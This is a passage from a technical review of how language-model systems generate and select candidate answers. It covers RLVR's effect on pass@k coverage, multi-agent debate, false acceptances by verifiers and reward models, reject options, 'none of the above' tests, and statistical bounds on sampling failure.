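One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. A base model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, especially given a thousand attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if its answer is right and an AI judge approves the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

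Several manual checks suggest that guessing explains only a small part of the base models' coverage. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning in 96 of 105 correct samples, and *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that most correct answers rested on valid reasoning. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

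The judge is also a weak point. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of the reasoning, but not the final answer. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning barely changed the verdicts either, so the test gives little reason to think the judge reliably caught bad reasoning. It did reject some solutions, since the stricter measure was on average 19.7 percentage points below pass@k on older models, though only 4.1 points below on newer ones.

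Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO, a common training algorithm, makes sound reasoning more likely on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. The proof requires each batch of samples to include both successes and failures, because GRPO compares each sample's reward with the batch average. If every sample fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each sample has a 0.1% chance of success, all eight samples in a batch of eight fail 99.2% of the time. So this kind of training also depends on having an acceptable candidate, and the theorem does not show that it can teach a model to solve problems the base model almost never solves.

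#### Longer and broader training

Wen and colleagues describe another reply, from a 2025 paper by Liu and others, which suggested that earlier experiments had trained models within one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. That paper reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues cite another team that found significant gains for k up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues found that coverage fell as they continued training on the same problems, which suggests that more steps alone are not enough.

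Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for both sets of results. Training typically uses eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise coverage, but it does concentrate the model on its favourite solutions. (The estimate is rough. A problem with a true success chance of 1% also yields a success in eight attempts now and then, and its pass@256 is 92%.)

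When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through the MATH training problems, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% after the fifth pass to 37.7% after the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Their method also penalises wrong answers, which presumably helped by making the usual mistakes less likely.

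*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Learning on hard problems can expand the set of problems a model solves, but forgetting on easier ones can hide the gain. In unfamiliar subjects, where the model forgets less, pass@k can rise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer does, since a higher pass@1 can conceal those losses. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

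The narrowing may also be partly reversible. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines Countdown, a number puzzle that can have several solutions. Trained models rarely chose some opening steps but could still finish a solution from them. Changes aimed at the opening step restored up to 38% of the range of solutions without lowering pass@1.

Narrowing is not universal either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 training checkpoints. On grade-school mathematics, first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage with 256 samples from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, but a small gain in ability would explain the rise in coverage equally well.

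The results vary with the length of training, the choice of problems and the number of samples, k. A designer who replaces a base model with a trained one therefore has to measure coverage again, using the number of samples the system will draw.

Training a model to copy a stronger one has a clearer effect. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had higher coverage than its base model at every k they plotted. The model learned approaches from those solutions that it would seldom have produced by itself.

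### Why twenty similar samples cover little more than one

Repeated sampling helps little when a model gives the same answer to a problem almost every time. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each problem 99% of the time, and that answer is right on 30% of problems. On the other 70%, one in ten of its other answers is right, so each sample has a 0.1% chance of success. Twenty samples then raise coverage only from about 30% to 31%. A model with a 30% chance of success per sample on every problem would have nearly the same accuracy on the first attempt, but its coverage with twenty samples would be 99.9%.

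The samples in this example are statistically independent, since the model makes a fresh random choice each time. They look alike because the model puts almost all the probability on one answer. Checking that a system draws its samples independently therefore does not show that the extra samples add anything.

Choosing words more randomly has a limited effect on coverage, since differently worded answers may still take the same approach to the problem. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's output to match the base model's, the trained model's coverage at large k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's.

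Using several models helps only if they fail on different problems. *When Debate Helps* tests this with a pool of 500 near-copies of Qwen3-4B, made by adding small random changes to its weights. On the 200 MATH500 problems used to choose agents, at least one of the two most accurate copies solved 188, and both solved 182. On 300 new problems, the best copy solved 88.3%, and adding the next three raised the share solved by at least one copy to 92.7%.

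The researchers then chose copies by how many additional problems each one covered, instead of by accuracy. Using labelled answers, they found four copies that covered 94.3% of the new problems. A method that used only agreement between answers reached 93.7%, even though one of its four copies ranked 181st in accuracy. These gains over choosing by accuracy are five and three questions out of 300, so they are weak evidence that choosing by added coverage is better. The results show how little near-copies add, but not whether models from different developers overlap as much.

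### What debate does to the first answers

*When Debate Helps* mainly studies multi-agent debate, in which models discuss and revise their answers before a vote. In its experiments, four agents hold five rounds of discussion, and a judge breaks any tie in the vote.

Compared with a vote on the first answers, discussion can have three effects. It can recover a right answer that only a minority of the agents gave, find a right answer that no agent gave at first, or spoil a question that the vote would have got right. As shares of all questions, these give

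**gain over voting = recovered minority answers + newly found answers − damage.**

This equation is exact because every question whose final result differs from the first vote falls under one of the three terms. The table applies it to 300 multiple-choice questions from several academic subjects. The researchers chose the agents using a mathematics competition and kept the same ones for this test.

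| Model and way of choosing agents | First vote right | Right answer among the first four | Recovered | New | Damaged | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by agreement | 217 | 252 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 229 |
| Qwen3-4B, by labels | 226 | 251 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 230 |
| OLMo-3-7B, by agreement | 166 | 210 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 175 |
| OLMo-3-7B, by labels | 162 | 208 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 169 |

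In the test with Qwen3-4B agents chosen by agreement, at least one first answer was right on 84.0% of questions. By the last round, this share had fallen to 76.3%, which was also the final accuracy, so the system selected the right answer every time one was still present. Of the 252 questions with a right first answer, the agents had lost that answer by the last round on 25. In 19 of these, only a minority had given the right answer and the agents did not adopt it. In the other six, the right answer had won the first vote. A better judge at the end could have helped with those 25 only if it could also see the first answers.

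When all four agents first answered a question wrongly, discussion rarely led them to the right answer. In this test, the final answer was right on two of 48 such questions. Across all four tests, it was right on six of 279, or about 2%.

The success rate was higher in the main experiments, averaging 7% to 10% over five benchmarks on questions where no agent's first answer was right. Some of those successes may be luck, since three of the five benchmarks are multiple choice. If all four agents start with the same wrong option out of four, a random switch to another option is right a third of the time.

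On average, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 84.0% at the start to 85.3% after one round, then fell to 79.3% after five. Over the five rounds, unanimous agreement rose from 66% of questions to 96%. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% after the first round and then changed little. Stopping early, or keeping the first answers for the final judge, would preserve candidates that later rounds discard.

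Discussion improved selection. The final judge reached 76.5% accuracy when applied to the first answers and 78.5% after three rounds of discussion. But some models failed to use correct answers they had already generated. On 3% to 6% of MATH500 questions, a minority of OLMo-3-7B's first answers were correct, and discussion still left every group slightly less accurate than its first vote.

In a separate experiment, the researchers held the candidate answers fixed and changed only the messages that an agent read. Three messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. Messages that stated no answer also helped more when their reasoning was correct. The agents therefore responded to evidence and not just to the number of votes.

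Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion did more damage with older models. On common-sense questions, two rounds of discussion lowered accuracy in all ten groups they tested. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%.

Pressure from a majority seems to be one cause. In Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents tried to work out which characters in a logic puzzle were lying. Those that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, depending on the model.

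Even so, discussion raised the share of fully solved four-character puzzles from 17% to 69%. The agents discussed one character at a time, so they may have assembled complete solutions that none had proposed at the start. Debate could therefore help more on tasks that divide into checkable parts than the multiple-choice tests suggest. Wu and colleagues also found that diversity could not make up for a team of weak models.

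### Safe actions in open settings

All these measurements use tasks whose answers can be checked against an answer key, a set of tests or a puzzle's known solution. Open-ended tasks often have no such check. *When Debate Helps* notes in its limitations section that such tasks may need a different definition of coverage, because its method relies on grouping matching answers.

Tests can also omit some safety requirements. Suppose a coding agent has a 30% chance per sample of writing a fix that passes the tests, but only one in ten of those fixes also leaves the user's data intact. With five samples, the chance that at least one passes the tests (pass@5) is 83%, but the chance that at least one passes and preserves the data is only 14%. To measure the second figure, somebody has to define the relevant harms and check the fixes for them.

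This inspection is even harder for physical actions, because researchers cannot let a robot try 256 plans in an occupied kitchen the way they can run a program 256 times in an isolated copy of a computer. They can instead use a simulator or ask people to mark written plans, as Ren and colleagues did for KnowNo's calibration scenarios. The resulting figure applies to the situations they included and depends on whether the markers or the simulator detect the danger.

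Benchmarks also generally contain problems that have solutions, so coverage of 98% means that the model found a solution to 98% of problems that have one. In an emergency, every available action may do some harm, and a model that has always found a solution in tests may have had no practice at recognising when there is none.

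## Experiments in which every candidate is unacceptable

### How false acceptances add up

If no candidate is acceptable, the best thing a system can do is refuse the whole set. To do that, the selector has to reject every candidate on the list, and a longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that all the candidates are bad and that the selector wrongly passes each one 2% of the time, independently. With one candidate, the system accepts a bad answer in 2% of cases. With 32 candidates, it does so in 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. (If the 32 were near-copies, the selector would tend to pass or reject them together, and the figure would be closer to 2%.)

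Often a few samples are good. Suppose 1% of samples are good and always pass the check, and 5% of bad samples also pass. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 good ones and 495 bad ones pass, so only about 17% of accepted answers are good. Drawing more samples does not change this share.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that returns one of the accepted samples at random and refuses if there are none. Let a be the chance that a sample is both good and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. With n samples,

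**P(good answer returned) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).**

In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0595.

| Samples | At least one good sample | Good answer returned | Bad answer returned | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 32 | 28% | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% | under 1% |

The extra samples mostly replace refusals with wrong answers. The selector could accept only about one bad sample in 900 if nine in ten accepted answers were to be good.

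*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studies models that train on their own filtered solutions. It uses Bayes' theorem to derive the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which grows as the model's ability falls. If the model never produces a correct answer, every accepted answer is wrong, even if the selector rarely accepts anything.

### Sampling until a test passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect with two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The system accepted a program if it passed the original tests, which are incomplete. The researchers counted it as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of tests. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after each number's decimal point, and the original tests missed the error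 because they contained only whole numbers.

Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's level. Stroebl and colleagues also gave each system one point for a right program, nothing for a refusal and a penalty for a wrong program. With a penalty of four points, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty, it was better to make no attempts.

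The best limit is low partly because tasks differ in difficulty. On easy tasks, a program passes the tests within a few attempts, so a task that still has no passing program is probably hard. The theoretical model that accompanies the experiments assumes that 58% of tasks are easy for Llama 3.1 8B. Each attempt has an 87% chance of producing a correct program on these tasks and a 13% chance on the rest. In the model, the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The table gives the chances at each attempt if the tests rejected all earlier attempts.

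| Attempt | Task is hard | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

From the third attempt on, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

A stronger model produces fewer wrong programs, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, wrong programs make up 12% of the weak model's accepted programs and 3% of the strong model's. But on a task that neither model can solve, every accepted program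 is wrong, and at these rates the strong model's programs would pass about twenty times as often.

Recalibrating a selector that gives scores can remove this effect. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model on mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. After he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only 9 did. A designer who upgrades the generating model therefore needs to measure the selector's errors again.

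Adding judges does not always help either. A third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems convinced at least six of eight AI judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate of 51%, only about 15% of the answers would have done so. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced that share by a quarter.

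Stricter selection can reduce the share of problems solved when the system has few candidates. In one experiment, a coding agent made a single attempt at each of a set of real software problems. Filtering these attempts with an AI judge lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no others.

### A reward model with a reject option

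Reward models trained on comparisons alone cannot show that every response is bad, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the constant by letting annotators reject all the responses and giving that choice a score of zero. If J responses have scores r₁ to r_J, the chance that an annotator chooses response i is

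**P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / (1 + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_J)).**

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the term for rejection. Most annotators would accept a response with a positive score rather than reject it.

In the earlier example of two plans that both put metal in the microwave, scores of 2 and 0 fitted the annotators' comparisons as well as scores of −3 and −5. If annotators can also reject both plans, the first pair of scores predicts that 11% will do so, and the second pair predicts 95%.

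Rho and Lee tested the idea on a very small scale. A model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a response was acceptable if its tone was more positive than negative. They simulated human annotators' choices by taking true scores from a separate sentiment classifier and adding random noise, then trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

The first experiment used best-of-n sampling with a threshold of zero. The number of bad responses that the reward model rated acceptable rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the top response improved. Picking the highest score out of 32 favours responses that the reward model has overrated, so a threshold that works for one sample is too low for the best of many.

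The proposed remedy raises the threshold as the number of samples grows. The researchers generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and used a statistical test to find the hard ones. In practice, a prompt was hard if at most one of its 150 responses scored above zero. They then pooled the scores from these prompts. If F(r) is the share of pooled scores at or below r, the threshold τ for n samples satisfies

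**F(τ)ⁿ = F(0).**

Suppose that 0.5% of responses to hard prompts score above a threshold of zero. The best of 32 responses then passes 15% of the time. The formula lowers this to 0.5% by setting a threshold that only about one response in 6,400 exceeds. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for four samples and 0.75 for 32.

The full procedure, "best of mini-N in-loop", draws responses in rounds. In the main test, the system drew 16 responses and returned the best if it scored above 0.60. Otherwise it drew another 16 and refused if the best of all 32 did not score above 0.75.

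| Outcome | Best of 32, threshold of zero | Two rounds of 16, calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Good response accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Bad response accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Good response rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Bad response rejected | 177 | 336 |

False acceptances fell by 70%, but the system also rejected about a third of the good responses, compared with 5% before. It rejected roughly three more good responses for each bad one it avoided. If a refusal has zero value, this is worthwhile only if a bad response does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a good one does good.

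The calibration also depends on the reward model it is meant to correct. If that model consistently overrates one kind of bad response, prompts that produce them will not look hard, and their scores will not affect the threshold. The experiment shows that the method can work when the reward model's errors are mostly noise. It gives little evidence about human judgements of safety, where errors may be more systematic.

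Human annotators have already produced the kind of data this method needs. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare pairs of chatbot responses and let them choose "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. They then excluded those annotations from the dataset. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons, with three to five people judging each pair, and removed a pair if even one person called both responses invalid. If each annotator had an independent 50% chance of calling a hopeless pair invalid, this rule would remove 88% of such pairs with three annotators and 97% with five.

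### Removing the right answer from a test

Multiple-choice questions let researchers control whether the candidates include a right answer. Researchers can delete the right option and allow the model to abstain, or replace that option with "none of the other answers".

For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this new option was correct. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. These figures are imprecise because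 there were only 68 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 3 to 19 points.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models partly match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. Other studies found similar drops. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose "none of the above" in fewer than half of the cases where it was correct. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% on the altered questions, and that fine-tuning raised it to 57.7%. Since fine-tuning recovered much of the loss, part of the problem may be that models are rarely trained on questions where "none" is right.

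A model's confidence may not reveal that the right answer is missing either. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos. With the right answer removed, the models were nearly as confident in the wrong option they chose as they had been in their original choices. In most cases, they gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero. The researchers tried that option in all four positions for one model and found that its position did not explain the failure.

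Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, retested the problem on newer models with 1,118 mathematics questions. They removed the correct answer from each question's ten options, leaving nine wrong ones. A model could choose a wrong option and lose a point, or abstain and lose nothing. Kim and Jung instructed it to abstain if no option was valid. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in every run of the original test.

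| Model | Original accuracy | Chose a wrong option, all questions | Chose a wrong option, reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash had almost the same accuracy on the original questions, but Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option about twice as often once the right one was removed. Accuracy on ordinary tests is therefore a poor predictor of how a model handles a list with no right answer.

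Instructions had a large effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option for 31.2% of the questions it could reliably solve when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, but for 9.1% when the prompt also raised the possibility that no option was valid. Halving or doubling the penalty changed each model's rate by less than two percentage points. On a smaller test covering several subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it could reliably solve. Kim and Jung caution against comparing this directly with the mathematics results, since the questions and the number of options differ.

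*Decision models* are a recent kind of selector that returns a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. The probabilities must add up to one, even when every choice is wrong. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave such models lists with no correct choice, taken from tasks such as choosing software tools. Two models, Jev and Liquid d1, answered every time, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87. These averages are well above 0.25, the example threshold for selecting a choice in Jev's documentation. A third model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, can refuse.

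For a system that generates its own candidates, these error rates determine how often a sampling failure leads to a bad answer. In the worked example with twenty samples, 9.8% of prompts had no acceptable candidate. Without a reject option, the system would return a bad answer to all of them. With a selector that could reject every candidate but wrongly accepted one in 10% of these cases, the system would return a bad answer to about 1% of all prompts. If the selector wrongly accepted one in 42% of these cases, the figure would be about 4%.

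### Whether "none of the above" makes a question harder

The drops may instead occur because the new wording makes the questions harder. Someone who recognises the right answer can choose it without examining the others, but choosing "none of the above" requires ruling out every other option. Education researchers have studied this effect in human test-takers for decades, and *None of the Above, Less of the Right* draws a parallel between people and language models. Medical questions also often ask for the best answer, so the second-best option may be defensible once the best one is removed.

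Comparing two altered versions of each question can help separate these explanations. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) alters questions about medical images in two ways. One version adds the option "None of the options is correct" and keeps the right answer, while the other replaces the right answer with that option. A fall in accuracy in the first version would show that the extra option is itself distracting. A further fall in the second would show that models have trouble recognising a list of wrong answers, though some of that trouble would still come from having to rule out every option.

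The mathematics test avoids some of these problems. Models could abstain instead of choosing an oddly worded option, and the researchers filtered out questions where another option might be right. A model that had solved a question in every run only had to solve it again and notice that its answer was missing, so most of the remaining errors probably did not come from ignorance of the subject. But the large effect of the instructions suggests that some failures in earlier studies came from models assuming, as test-takers usually can, that one option must be right.

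A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on a test made up only of lists without a right answer. *DialToM* (2026), a test of predicting how conversations will continue, therefore also measures how often models choose "none of the above" when a right answer is present. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose it in 53% to 99% of the cases where it was right. They chose it wrongly at most about a tenth as often, so they were not simply falling back on it when confused.

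Some models seem to choose "none of the above" without recognizing why no answer is justified. *RealFin* (2026) removed information from finance questions so that no answer was justified, and checked whether each model's explanation identified what was missing. Several models chose "none of the above" more than 85% of the time, but gave a valid reason in only 8% to 30% of cases. A selector that rejects a list for the wrong reason may still prevent harm in that instance, but designers have less reason to expect it to do so on unfamiliar lists.

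The proportion of questions without a right answer also affects which model scores highest. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) shows that increasing this proportion favours models that readily choose "none of the above", even if no model changes its answer to any question. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions that have a right answer and rejects 50% of lists that don't contain one, while another achieves 75% on both. The first scores higher overall if one list in ten has no right answer (86% against 75%), but the second scores higher if half have none (75% against 70%). A designer therefore needs to estimate how often the system's own candidate sets will contain nothing acceptable before using such a test to choose a selector.

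A "none of the above" option can also serve as a warning signal without being a possible answer. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) adds this option to the model's generated answers but always selects one of the real answers. The method lowers its confidence in the selected answer as the probability of "none" rises. A designer could have the system call a person when that probability rises slightly, even if the model would never choose "none". The video test results suggest that the threshold for calling a person might have to be very low.

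### Whether people notice missing options

When a system such as KnowNo asks a person for help, that person may have to notice that none of the listed options is acceptable. Two lines of research on people seem to conflict on whether showing them a list helps.

In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated each branch's share of failures, and gave 8% on average to "all other problems".

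A second group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those three, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but it put 14% there. When the researchers removed the other three named branches instead, the figure should have been 61% but was 23%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error, and asking people to think about what was missing only partly corrected it. Some of the shortfall may have occurred because participants assigned omitted causes to a remaining branch, for instance by counting a starter fault as a battery problem.

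Eleni Straitouri and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about limiting people's options. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2023), they proposed showing an expert only the labels in a conformal prediction set and requiring the expert to choose one of them. Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024) with 2,751 participants, who identified objects in distorted photographs, with 16 possible labels. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate on average than those who could also choose a label outside it.

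In the fault-tree study, the researchers removed common causes from a list and asked participants to estimate how much was missing. In the photograph study, participants chose a label from a smaller set drawn from a complete list of 16. The smaller set usually contained the right label, and the researchers could measure how often it did by using labelled photographs.

A simple calculation shows when a person should be free to leave the list. Let c be the probability that the list contains the right answer. Let g be the chance that, when it does not, the person looks beyond the list and finds the answer. Let h be the chance that, when the list does contain it, the freedom to leave costs the person an answer they would otherwise have got right. Allowing people to leave the list improves accuracy if

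**(1 − c) × g > c × h.**

Suppose h is 5%. If the list contains the right answer 95% of the time, g would have to be above 95% to justify letting people go outside the list, so it is better to confine them to it. If the list contains the right answer only 70% of the time, g needs to be only about 12%. The photograph study resembles the first case, and a robot planner that often fails to write an acceptable plan resembles the second. The fault-tree results suggest that g may be low for such a planner unless the system prompts people to look for missing options.

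An average value of c can hide cases where confinement does harm. Suppose the list contains the right answer in 99% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and one case in ten is unfamiliar. The average is 94%, which seems to favour confinement, but in unfamiliar cases people would gain from leaving the list if g were above 5%. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri et al., 2024) addresses a related problem, in which a person who would have been right alone can be wrong when the set excludes the right label, and proposes a way to limit how often this happens.

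Accuracy also doesn't distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones. If a robot can safely stop, its supervisor should have a way to reject every plan, even when the list is usually good. Asking the supervisor to suggest a plan before seeing the robot's list might also help, because the list won't have narrowed their thinking yet.

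## Statistical checks on candidate coverage and their limits

How much a reject option matters depends on how often the selector faces a list with no acceptable candidate. One can estimate this rate of sampling failure directly by generating candidates for N labelled cases, exactly as the system would in use, and counting the cases in which every candidate is unacceptable. If there are m such cases, the estimate is m/N. This estimate can fall below the true rate by chance, so a guarantee about the next case needs a further step.

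### A bound that holds on average

MiRD, the question-answering method that Hu and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces m/N with

**(m + 1) / (N + 1).**

In the proof, each case has a value of 1 if all its candidates are unacceptable and 0 otherwise, including the next case, whose value is not yet known. If the N + 1 cases are exchangeable, each has the same chance of being a 1, and this chance equals the expected average of all N + 1 values. The labelled cases add m to the total and the new case adds at most 1, so the average is at most (m + 1)/(N + 1). The proof does not depend on the model or on how its samples relate to one another.

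With 40 failures in 400 cases, the formula gives 10.2%, and with no failures it gives 0.25%. Like the basic conformal guarantee, these bounds hold only on average over many calibration sets, and the figure from a single set can be too low. At a true rate of 0.5%, about 13% of calibration sets with 400 cases contain no failures, and a team using one of those sets would report half the true rate. At a true rate of 5%, the formula gives less than 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets of that size.

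### A bound for one calibration set

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson method from 1934 to bound the failure rate at a stated confidence level. The bound is the largest failure rate R at which the probability of m or fewer failures in N cases is at least δ. With δ = 5%, the bound is at or above the true rate for at least 95% of calibration sets. When m = 0, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − R)ᴺ, so R = 1 − δ^(1/N).

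| Failures in 400 cases | Bound on average (MiRD) | Bound with 95% confidence (Clopper–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 1.18% |
| 5 | 1.50% | 2.61% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 12.8% |

Hu and colleagues count MiRD's lower figures as an advantage. The figures are lower because MiRD's guarantee is weaker, and the 95% bound is more useful to a team with only one calibration set.

SAFER also uses the bound to decide how many samples to draw. It computes the bound for every number of samples up to a cap and picks the smallest number for which the bound is within the user's limit. If no number meets the limit, SAFER refuses the whole task. Trying many numbers doesn't increase the chance of error, because adding samples to a list can never remove an acceptable answer, so the failure rate never rises as the list grows. SAFER can therefore choose too few samples only if the bound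 is wrong at the largest number whose true failure rate is above the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues compared SAFER with TRON, which assumes that sampling always produces an acceptable answer. With the OpenChat-3.5 model on TriviaQA and a limit of 3%, TRON's sampling failure rate was above 6%, while SAFER stayed within the limit.

### From the candidates to the final set

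Both methods then filter the samples, which adds selection failures. If f limits sampling failure and g limits selection failure when an acceptable answer is present, the total failure rate is at most

**f + g − f × g.**

For f = 10.2% and g = 20%, this is 28.2%.

SAFER sets its filter using only the calibration questions that have an acceptable sample. Discarding the others does no harm because f already accounts for them. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and g = 10%, the filter reduced the average number of answers per set from 7.9 to 5.5. The paper states its total bound with 95% confidence, but the proof seems to support that confidence only for the sampling step. The filter's limit g applies to an average over calibration sets, so a particular calibration set can exceed it.

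MiRD keeps every calibration question and scores it by the model's uncertainty about the reference answer, which is one minus the share of samples that agree with that answer. A question with no matching sample gets the maximum score of 1. The threshold is the usual conformal one, and the selector keeps every sampled answer whose uncertainty is at or below this threshold.

This step also assumes that when the new question has an acceptable sample, its score is exchangeable with the calibration scores. Even if the questions are exchangeable, these scores may not be, because the calibration scores include those of failed questions, while the new question is assumed to have an acceptable sample. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest a partial test that compares the scores of reference answers with those of acceptable samples.

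They also give an argument for this score that does not need the assumption. Adding scores of 1 to the calibration data can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold can only add answers to the set. MiRD therefore keeps an acceptable answer at least as often as a method that calibrates only on successful questions, and that method's guarantee follows from ordinary exchangeability.

In the example with 40 failures in 400 questions and g = 20%, calibrating on the successful questions would put the threshold at the 289th of 360 scores. MiRD puts it at the 321st, which gives a total failure rate of about 20%, as in the earlier table. This is well below the bound of 28.2% because the higher threshold has already compensated for the sampling failures.

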